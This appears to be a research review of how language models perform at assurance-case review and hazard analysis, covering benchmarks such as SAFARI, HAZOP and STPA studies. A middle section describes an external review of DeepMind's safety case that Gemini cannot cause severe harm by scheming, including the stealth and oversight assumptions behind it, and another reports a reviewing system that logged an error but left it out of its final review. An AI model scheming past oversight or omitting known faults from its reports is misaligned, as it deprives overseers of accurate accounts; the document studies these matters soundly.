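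The answer also depends on what counts as a match. If a stricter judge rejected eight of the 23 shared doubts because they were pairs like the two about abstraction, $N$ would rise to 107. The HARDENS comparison shows how subtle these judgements are. Configuration management and version control are on opposite sides of the table, although many engineers would treat version control as part of configuration management. The table lists traceability as raised only by ChatGPT, but another of Bloomfield's slides shows both models raising it in almost the same words. A team could reasonably use two models to get a longer list of doubts, but it shouldn't use the overlap to decide that the search is nearly finished.

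### Measuring a loss of understanding

People tend to think they understand complex things until they have to explain them step by step, so asking engineers whether they understand their system is not enough. Bloomfield suggests three better tests. An experimenter could show reviewers a plausible but logically flawed output and see whether they notice the flaw, ask them to retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or take the automated tool away and ask them to defend the case without it.

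One team could write its own assurance case for the cruise control while another edited a model's draft. A month later, without the model or the document, each engineer would answer questions such as how a new radar supplier would affect the main claim M. If the editors did clearly worse despite having produced an equally good document, Bloomfield would be right that automation can weaken engineers' own understanding.

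Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on assurance cases. Bloomfield calls his proposals preliminary. One is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which a decision maker sets out what they understand and why it is enough. Another is to build in deliberate pauses that make reviewers question a tool's output. In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (May 2026), Stroud was still asking how to balance the benefits of automation against the loss of understanding.

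The closest evidence comes from programming. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java program themselves and another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs for the participants to find. The participants did not know about this test beforehand, so they had no reason to study the code unusually hard. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the test 20% faster. The chatbot had saved them significant programming time, but comprehension was significantly worse among those who relied on it heavily and engaged little with the task.

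Other experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In one, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had the AI write code for them. Another, with 21 people, found no major difference. In a third, 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which does more of the work by itself. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code.

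Studies of learning and writing suggest that the damage can last and that the order of work matters. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who studied in traditional ways. In another experiment, people did best on a later task without ChatGPT if they had first come up with their own ideas and then used it to improve them, which is the order Siddique's theory favours.

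None of these tasks is much like writing a safety case. A Java method takes minutes, while a team may work on a case for months and discuss it at length, so people have many more chances to learn what is in it. But a safety engineer also needs to remember more than a programmer hunting for planted errors, and for longer. The website result is the most worrying for assurance, because researchers are already building agents that look up the documents and draft the case themselves. An engineer would have found out about the weather by reading those documents.

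## Whether models can review and criticise an argument

An incomplete list of doubts can still help an engineer, but a review has to do more, because people will assume that any part of a case the reviewer doesn't criticise is sound. The researchers described so far disagree most sharply about using models for review. Viger's group would not rely on a model to confirm that any part of a case is sound, and Bloomfield would leave the logical checks to a program and have people argue about the rest. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, used language models to review and grade whole cases.

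### From reading a case to attacking it

The SCSC standard divides a review into four stages. Each is harder than the one before and depends on it, so a reviewer who gets stuck at one may have little reason to continue.

| Stage | What the reviewer checks | Example of a flaw in a cruise-control case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension | What the claims, context and evidence are, and how they connect | Nobody can tell whether the brake records belong to C2 or C3. |
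| 2. Well-formedness | Loops, claims without support, evidence without a role | C3 has nothing beneath it. |
| 3. Expressive sufficiency | Whether the terms and steps are clear enough to judge | The context K does not define "safe distance". |
| 4. Criticism and defeat | Whether the premises, if true, are strong enough for the conclusion | No subclaim deals with a car that cuts in. |

The first stage should be quick if the argument is already in GSN. If it is in several hundred pages of prose, reviewers may first have to extract it ("industrial archaeology" in the standard), and their comments then tend to be about presentation. The second stage is mechanical enough that, under the standard, software is expected to do some of it.

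The standard suggests several questions for the fourth stage. One is whether the evidence covers the whole claim, since an argument about all hazards may have evidence for only some of them. Another is whether two pieces of evidence are independent. If the simulation and the code analysis in E2 both assume the same wrong braking delay, the second adds little. A third is whether the evidence is relevant, since tests of last year's software may not apply to this year's. Reviewers also need to know when to stop, because an assurance argument is never a strict proof, and someone can always imagine a circumstance in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

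After these four stages, the standard adds an audit of the evidence, in which reviewers check that each document exists and supports the claim that cites it. A reviewer needs both the fourth stage and the audit to find D1, because only the test report records the weather. According to the standard, the search for counter-evidence is one of the hardest parts of the work, because it is open-ended and noticing what a case leaves out takes extensive knowledge of the field.

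### Four models review four cases

Yu and colleagues turned each of the four stages into a prompt. They collected five published GSN cases, which covered a lane management system, Baidu Apollo's trajectory prediction, an infusion pump, an instant-messaging server and a highly automated car. Each case had between 24 and 76 elements, far fewer than an industrial case has. The team converted the diagrams into indented text, used one case as a worked example and had the models review the other four. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

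Each prompt had three versions. The plainest contained an explanation of GSN, the case and a description of one stage of review. The second added instructions to work in steps, naming each issue, describing it and suggesting a fix, all in a fixed notation. The third added the worked example and a human-written review of it. Every prompt included an instruction to grade the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (too flawed to support certification). The team ran everything five times, producing 960 reviews.

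Two of the co-authors separately rated a random sample of these reviews and met to agree on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 alone, so the published scores are one person's opinion, and that person helped to develop the method. There were three scales, again with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst:

- informativeness, or how concretely the review explains what is wrong, where and why;
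- coherence, or how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements;
- usefulness, or how much it would help the people who wrote the case.

The team did not plant any flaws, but it knew that two of the cases already had structural errors. The infusion-pump and messaging cases both used some labels more than once, and the messaging case left some goals unsupported because the paper it came from lacked space.

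DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. With the fullest prompt, it averaged 1.95 over the three scales (lower is better), followed by GPT-4.1 at 2.19, GPT-4o at 2.49 and Gemini at 2.53. With the plainest prompt, all four averaged about 3 or worse. The scores for usefulness alone are worse, as the table shows for the fullest prompt.

| Model | Comprehension | Well-formedness | Expressive sufficiency | Criticism and defeat |
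|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

On criticism and defeat, the same reviews scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness, which is close to perfect. The models wrote detailed, specific criticisms that the scorer found only moderately useful, and averaging the scales hides this difference. The stepwise prompts improved informativeness more than anything else, which isn't surprising, since they included instructions to supply the details that count towards this score.

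### Where the reviews went wrong

Three of the four models were most useful for checking well-formedness, where engineers need them least because a short script would find every repeated label in a case. Gemini was no more useful on well-formedness than on comprehension, and it sometimes found repeated labels but left them out of its suggestions. The models reliably found at least half of the repeated labels, and GPT-4.1 found all five in one review of the infusion-pump case. They also overlooked some unsupported goals, and with the stepwise prompts some models missed departures from GSN's naming rules that they had caught with the plain prompt.

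G3, one of the repeated labels in the infusion-pump case, stood for both "overinfusion is mitigated" and "underinfusion is mitigated". The first goal had no supporting argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis, as a reviewer should. Gemini flagged both goals as lacking support, although the second had plenty of support. A regulator reading a summary of the review might miss Gemini's mistake, though an engineer who knew the case would spot it at once.

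On expressive sufficiency, the models often produced objections about documents that the cases mentioned but the prompts did not include. Yu and colleagues treat these objections as false alarms, since the documents exist and the developers know what is in them. That seems a little harsh, because a human reviewer without the documents would be right to ask for them. The objections arose partly because the experiment left the documents out.

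The published example of criticism comes from DeepSeek-R1's review of the Apollo case. Two claims rest on the same operational testing logs, and the model objected that the logs might not support both unless they covered design as well as operation. The question is sensible, but the answer depends on logs the model had never seen. Yu and colleagues report no objection to the one-millimetre limit on prediction errors or to the one-word hazard analysis, either of which would have been more impressive. They conclude that models can help human reviewers by pointing out possible problems but cannot yet replace the reviewers.

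### Scoring without an answer key

Yu and colleagues could not measure how many flaws the models missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in those cases. The models' own grades are no substitute. They averaged between 2.5 and 3.75, so the models seemed to agree roughly that the cases needed some work, but their agreement on the grades for particular cases was close to chance level. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the stages and prompts.

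Human experts can disagree just as badly. Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, the measure from *CoDefeater*, to compare two reviewers' scores for the defeaters that Viger's group had generated for the cruise-control and collider cases. On the "why" part of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers' scores of 0, 1 or 2 matched 42 times, an observed agreement ($p_o$) of 0.56.

To find the agreement that chance would produce, suppose each reviewer had handed out the same scores but in a random order. The first gave one 0, nineteen 1s and fifty-five 2s. The second gave one 0, twenty-four 1s and fifty 2s. The expected share of matches is then

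$$p_e = \frac{1 \times 1 + 19 \times 24 + 55 \times 50}{75^2} = \frac{3207}{5625} \approx 0.57,$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02.$$

The two experts agreed slightly less often than they would have by shuffling their own scores.

Kappa can be misleading when most of the scores are the same. If two reviewers agree on 86 of 100 items and each gives half the items a 1 and half a 2, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is a respectable 0.72. If each instead gives 90 items a 2 and ten a 1, chance agreement rises to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa falls to 0.22, although the reviewers still agree on 86 items. When nearly every item gets a 2, reviewers will often agree on a 2 by chance, so kappa depends almost entirely on the few items that got another score.

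About 70% of the cruise-control scores were 2s, so this effect accounts for part of the low figure. But the reviewers agreed only 56% of the time, which is poor when nearly every score is one of two numbers. They agreed more on "what" and "where", with kappas of 0.38 and 0.44. On the collider defeaters, all three kappas were between 0.15 and 0.33. The same effect may have influenced the models' grades in Yu's experiment, since their averages were all fairly close to the middle of the scale.

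### A program trained to settle the disagreement

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make the scoring more consistent by automating it. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn the text of each defeater into 768 numbers. They then trained a classifier, mainly on defeaters where the two reviewers had agreed, to predict the score from those numbers. Some versions also took account of how closely the defeater matched the part of the case it referred to. They tested the classifiers on 92 defeaters where the reviewers had disagreed.

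They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. The program's F1, calculated separately for each possible score and then combined in a weighted average, was 0.84, which could give the impression that the program settled most of the disputes.

However, the 0.84 appears to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. Neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why" anywhere in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, and either answer would count as correct. Judging from the published figures for the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, a program that always answered 2 would match at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42 items. The actual program answered 2 on 40 of the 42, and its F1 scores against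 each reviewer separately were only 0.43 and 0.49.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program agreed with the reviewers better than the reviewers agreed with each other. That comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because the defeaters in the test set were chosen because the reviewers disagreed about them. The reviewers' kappa on "why" was −0.50 on the test set and −0.02 on the full set. The program's kappas with the two reviewers were −0.09 and 0.10, about what chance would give.

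The reviewers scored only how specific and reasonable each part of a criticism was, so a program that matched their scores perfectly still would not tell an engineer whether the criticism was correct. The warning about iced-up infrared sensors could earn full marks for a car that has no such sensors. Even experts may agree and be wrong, for example if they share a mistaken belief about how radar behaves in spray. To check whether a criticism is correct, somebody has to compare it with the car or its test records.

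### Errors planted on purpose

Experimenters can plant a flaw in an argument so that they know what a reviewer should find. Nobody seems to have published such a test on assurance cases, but several groups ran them on scientific papers in 2026, using much newer models than Yu's. Scientific papers are a reasonable stand-in because they also argue from evidence to a conclusion.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a similar test on papers from eight fields. Litvak reports that the best system in that test caught 71.6%.

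Running the same model three times did not find more of Litvak's errors, but combining different systems brought the total to 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. For one of these, Litvak had removed the details of a study's advance registration and the statement that it reported every measure and every exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that worked. D1 is the same type of flaw because a fact about the tests is missing.

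GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and made 512 comments in total on the ten papers. Litvak did not check whether its other comments were right, though some probably were, since the original papers must have had faults of their own. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had the systems review clean copies. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10%. That is encouraging, because a reviewer that complained about everything would score well if tested only on planted errors.

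The choice of model made the biggest difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Replacing that sentence with 978 lines of instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 36.7% to 53.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Yu's finding that detailed prompts produce much better reviews may therefore not hold for the strongest current models.

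The result most relevant to assurance is about planted errors that misreported what a cited paper had found. In astrophysics papers, a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature. An assurance case is more like the astrophysics papers, because no model will know the test report for a new radar from its training. A model can't check whether the argument describes that report correctly without reading it.

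*ProReviewer* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one logical error planted in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and the others did worse. The systems ran on open models, some of them small, and were asked to write general reviews rather than look specifically for errors. In some failures, the system noted the error in its log but left it out of the final review. This is worrying because people may assume that a reviewer approves of whatever it doesn't criticise.

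Models can also find faults that nobody planted. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ScienceAgentBench, a human-reviewed set of test problems for AI agents. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed, including some that made problems impossible to solve. Given this result and the planted-error tests, a current model would likely review an assurance case considerably better than the models Yu and colleagues used.

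But many planted errors contradict something else in the same paper. If the cruise-control case described E1 as "tests on dry roads" while the context K included wet roads, a good current model would very probably detect the contradiction. The actual description of E1 does not mention the weather, so D1 contradicts nothing in the argument.

### What six people found in four person-months

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They each first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view.

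The case is an argument that Gemini cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its premises are that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests indicate Gemini does not have both. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but challenged its scope, its description of the system and the theory behind it.

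| What the reviewers challenged | What they used besides the argument itself |
|---|---|
| The case does not define "severe harm". | Safety literature, to propose a definition |
| It is unclear whether the case supported a real decision to deploy Gemini. | DeepMind's safety framework and its published description of the model |
| The "system" may or may not include tools, memory and safeguards. | Experience of how other industries describe a system |
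| "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google. | Knowledge of Google's products and its roughly 185,000 staff |
| The argument assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. | The history of major software failures |
| The sources cited do not establish how much awareness a model would need. | The sources themselves |

The reviewers' most interesting challenge is to the assumption about oversight. DeepMind reasoned that if ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, it will also stop a model that lacks exceptional stealth. The reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update, released without any stealth, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012,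 is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could answer that oversight is better at stopping deliberate sabotage.

The reviewers also judged how well the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks in DeepMind's tests, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The two people who weighed the evidence said the outputs were not directly useful but that working through the evidence was, which fits Bloomfield's view of how reviewers come to understand a case.

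A model given only the text of the argument could have identified the missing definition and perhaps some of the gaps in the logic. It might also have mentioned CrowdStrike, which was in the news worldwide. The other challenges required documents from outside the argument or experience of how engineers in other industries build a case. Nobody has an answer key for these criticisms either.

The reviewers wanted a model of the system in use and the hazard analysis that normally comes before a safety case, but DeepMind had published neither, if it had them. The reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for this material. Instead they spent part of the three months working out how Gemini might cause harm.

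## Whether models can judge the hazards beneath an argument

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard, and the rating decides how much work goes into controlling it. A wrong rating is hard to spot in the finished argument because the rest of the argument can be consistent with it. If an analyst underrates a hazard in the cruise control, the engineers will set weaker requirements, meet them, and cite genuine evidence that they did.

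### How a car hazard gets its rating

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers take one malfunction in one driving situation and rate it on three scales.

| Scale | Question | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could people be hurt? | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often do cars get into this situation? | E0 (almost never) to E4 (on most journeys) |
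| Controllability | Could the driver or others still avoid the harm? | C0 (generally controllable), C1 (at least 99% of drivers could), C2 (at least 90%), C3 (fewer than 90%) |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, but when none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result:

$$S + E + C = 10 \to \text{D}, \quad 9 \to \text{C}, \quad 8 \to \text{B}, \quad 7 \to \text{A}, \quad 6 \text{ or less} \to \text{QM}.$$

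Level D demands the most rigour. QM, short for "quality management", means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. A zero on any scale also means the hazard needs no special safety measures.

Suppose a fault makes the cruise control accelerate while the car is following a lorry on a motorway. A collision at that speed could kill, so severity is S3, and the situation is common enough for E4. An analyst pictures an alert driver, a dry road and a long gap, decides that nearly everyone would brake in time, and chooses C1. The ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. But the context K includes wet roads, and drivers who have left the speed to the car may be slow to notice the fault. If more than one driver in ten would hit the lorry, the correct rating is C3, which raises the level to ASIL D.

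That misjudgement changes what the engineers have to do. For level D, the standard's target for random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal is below $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times stricter than for B. The standard also highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a software decision can change the outcome by itself, but recommends them less strongly for B. If the team did everything level B requires, the assurance argument would have no visible gap.

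### Models rate 3,000 industrial cases

In *SAFARI*, the largest test of whether language models can make these judgements, Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) collected and anonymised 3,000 cases from real automotive projects. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force or torque that nobody asked for. They differ in manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and the position of other road users.

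Certified safety engineers produced the original analyses in workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The reviewers seem to have been checking existing ratings, so the 90% probably overstates how closely two engineers would agree if each rated the cases from scratch.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the hazard analysis task, a model describes the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. In the risk assessment task, it rates exposure, severity and controllability, states a safety goal, and estimates how long the fault can last before it causes harm. A program works out the ASIL from the three ratings, so the models can't lose marks by misreading the lookup table.

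Wu and colleagues set aside 1,000 cases for testing and ran nine models on them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every prompt contained three similar solved cases. Each model took the test twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first.

Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because some levels are much more common than others. The main measure is therefore macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, as in the scoring of defeaters by Rohlinger and colleagues. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Take 100 invented cases, of which 70 are QM, 20 are A, eight are B and two are C. A program that always answers QM is right 70% of the time. Its F1 for QM is

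$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} \approx 0.82,$$

but it scores zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.82 / 4, or about 0.21. The program looks fairly good on accuracy although it has dismissed every dangerous case.

GPT-5.5, answering directly, had the highest macro-F1 for ASIL in the experiment, at 0.261, and chose the same level as the engineers in 41.5% of cases. The table shows the results for four of the nine models.

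| Model | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, written reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 23.7% | 53.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 13.2% | 14.0% |

Graydon and Lehman had complained that nobody compares language models with simpler alternatives. Wu and colleagues did, using a short program with a few crude rules. For instance, it rates severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and it rates controllability C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than a safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The program scored 0.171 on ASIL, beating five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and on controllability it beat 13. The best models outperformed it on every scale, but a company that picked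 a model without testing it could easily choose one that performs worse than the program.

### Written reasoning and dismissed hazards

In SAFARI, asking models to reason step by step mostly made their risk ratings worse, although it often helps with mathematics and gives a reviewer something to inspect. Of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C, the models gave QM to 14.9% when they answered directly and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning first. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. All nine models also got worse at rating controllability.

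Yet ASIL accuracy rose for at least six of the nine. The likely reason is that QM is common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often is right more often but also dismisses more real hazards. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy more than doubled. A vendor of a hazard analysis tool could truthfully quote that improvement and still mislead a buyer who didn't ask about the dismissed hazards.

The written reasoning helped only with estimating how long a fault can last before it causes harm, where eight of the nine models improved. That estimate is calculated from speeds and distances, whereas judging controllability requires an opinion about what ordinary drivers will do.

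Some errors were overcautious. In one published example, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h as it approaches a junction, and a pedestrian is crossing 33 m ahead. The engineers rated the situation S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model agreed on the first two but chose C3, which gives ASIL D. The engineers' rating looks reasonable, because at 40 km/h a car covers about 11 m during one second of reaction time and can stop in another 8 m or so on a dry road, well short of the pedestrian. The model's mistake would make the car more expensive without making it more dangerous. But engineers can't assume that a model's errors will be cautious, because the same nine models dismissed so many real hazards.

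### Plausible descriptions with low scores

The hazard analysis results are harder to interpret. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded each description from 1 to 5 against the engineers' version, and Wu and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. All nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk when they answered directly. On hazard logic, which covers the chain of causes and how well it fits the situation, the best score was only 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original scale.

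The paper nevertheless calls the hazard descriptions plausible and says that models generally perform well at this part of the job. A score of 0.2 doesn't support the second claim. The first may well be true, because a plausible description can still leave out what made the particular situation dangerous.

One of the paper's examples shows both the problem and a weakness in the scoring. The engineers had written that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model wrote that the car unexpectedly accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. It left out the distance, which matters for controllability, and invented the straight road. It also left out the slope, but the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention one. Unless the full input did, the model lost marks for omitting a detail that only the engineers had.

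The same doubt applies to the risk ratings. Engineers in a workshop know the car, its brakes and its likely buyers, while the models had only eleven fields describing the situation. Severity, exposure and controllability are also partly matters of opinion, so teams at two companies could reasonably differ by a step. The study lacks a comparison with engineers from another company working from the same eleven fields. If those engineers scored 0.8, the models would be clearly inadequate, but if they scored 0.4, the task itself would explain much of the models' poor performance.

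SAFARI also covers only one malfunction and has no case at level D, so it doesn't test how models rate the hazards that need the most care. It included none of Anthropic's models, and the models it did test are no longer the best available. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and Google to Gemini 4. Nobody seems to have published results for the newer models. They would probably do better, though their controllability ratings may improve less than the rest because there is no formal rule for working them out.

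### Worksheets that resemble an expert's

A similar test comes from the chemical industry, where the HAZOP method of hazard analysis originated. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and a Llama model the same piping diagram and had each produce a full worksheet. All four worksheets were more than 86% similar to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the models' accident scenarios were valid.

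This result shows a flaw in replication checks. HAZOP worksheets share standard columns and much standard wording, so two can look alike even if one is mostly wrong about the plant. Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its validity rate was within the reported range, between 7 and 13 of those would be valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, which depend on people following them. Engineers usually prefer physical protection such as a relief valve.

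Speed makes this problem worse. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin had too few real industrial worksheets to check the output against, so they compared workflows with each other and asked experts for their opinions. If the rows were only as good as those in Lee and colleagues' study, an engineer would have to find and remove at least 126 of them.

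*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In this method, engineers ask whether each command in a system would be unsafe if it were left out, given, mistimed, or held for too long or too short a time. They then work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. In the study, GPT-4o received a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and human-written lists of losses and hazards. Annotators judged 39 of its 50 unsafe commands and 49 of its 50 scenarios correct and useful.

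The 39 is believable. One of the unsafe commands was that the automatic brake controller applies the brakes during take-off, a real danger that follows directly from the diagram. The 49 is not, because the list of hazards included some from entirely different systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about those. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one in which a satellite's communication error prevents it from collecting scientific data. The study defines a scenario unrelated to the system as incorrect, and counting all 22 as incorrect lowers the score to 27 out of 50. The authors acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the example in training, since it came from a public handbook.

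People did the early steps in that study. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and one other method on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses.

Two papers from the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 draw on more practical experience. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared models' hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Seldon concludes that the models show promise for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as a replacement for expertise. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried a series of elaborate prompts on a portable system for producing drinking water, and experts on the system reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness.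 They also present the model as an aid to the early stages of the work.

### Models that grade too generously

Reading hundreds of hazards is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model grade them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for household robots in *ARGOS*. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored 108 hazard scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced each one, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same scenarios. *ARGOS* reports that the model's scores were about 1.5 points too high. The published averages give a gap nearer 1.3, but the model still scored higher than the people in eight of nine comparisons.

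The model and the people also disagreed about which scenarios were better, so subtracting a constant from the model's generous scores would not correct them. For finding rare hazards, the people gave plain prompting 6.43 and step-by-step prompting 5.29, while the model gave them 6.24 and 6.66. The people complained that the step-by-step output was repetitive, and labelled some of it "Correct Nonsense". In a scenario about delivering hot water, it had mentioned the risk of slipping six times in different words.

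The best-performing method in *ARGOS* used rules about physical properties that experts had written. The rules stated, for example, that a child may suddenly move sideways and that a robot has to keep a delivery stable. The model inferred from them that if a robot carrying hot soup makes an emergency stop to avoid a child, the soup may spill and scald the child. Human evaluators scored this method at 7.26 for rare hazards. Bloomfield's proposal to put engineering knowledge into reusable theories is based on a similar idea, and the result suggests that current models benefit from being given such knowledge in writing.

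Graders can also miss real improvements. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write safety requirements for a self-driving system, using 58 questions with known answers, and then grade the results. The scores hardly changed when the model could look up technical documents. But when the team read some of the answers, they found that the ones written with the documents gave an engineer more to use. For a camera blinded by rain, one answer named the radar and lidar that the vehicle could use instead.

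SAFARI's grader did better than this. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers, with coefficients between 0.81 and 0.95 depending on the measure and the quality being graded. However, correlation shows only that scores rise and fall together, so a grader that gave every description one point more than the engineers did would still correlate perfectly with them. The low scores for hazard logic could therefore be somewhat too high or too low even if the grader ranked the models correctly.

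### Hazard analysis of the tool

A language model whose output can affect a car's safety could itself cause harm. Zafar and colleagues examined this risk in engineers' use of language models in general. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for STPA and applied STPA to such tools. They found hazards that an ordinary analysis would not raise. The tool might release a report that still contained errors, someone might tamper with the system description to steer the result, or two parts of an analysis might come from different versions of a model without anyone noticing.

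They derived 29 rules from these hazards. Twenty-one concern the analysis, such as writing measurable requirements and not inventing standards. The other eight concern the software around the model, such as logging every request and holding back a report until it passes certain checks. In 20 tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the 21 analysis rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

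The most useful part of the design is that the tool's own code creates a blank entry for every way each command could be unsafe, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. For the cruise control's braking command, the model would have to consider failing to brake, braking for no reason, braking too late and releasing the brakes too soon. The model can still write a poor answer, but any entry it skips stays visibly blank. However, the model also writes the list of commands, and a command it leaves out gets no entries.

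These rules control how the tool behaves, but they can't establish whether its judgements are right. If a model rates the accelerating cruise control C1 when it should be C3, the log will record which model gave the rating and when, but not that the rating was wrong. That record would help an investigator after an accident, and perhaps a reviewer before one.

### Finding hazards and weighing them

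Across these studies, models do best at tasks with a fixed format, such as naming the people at risk, applying a prompt word to each part of a system, and producing a first list of things that could go wrong. They do much worse at recognising which detail of a situation makes it dangerous, and worst at deciding how much a hazard matters.

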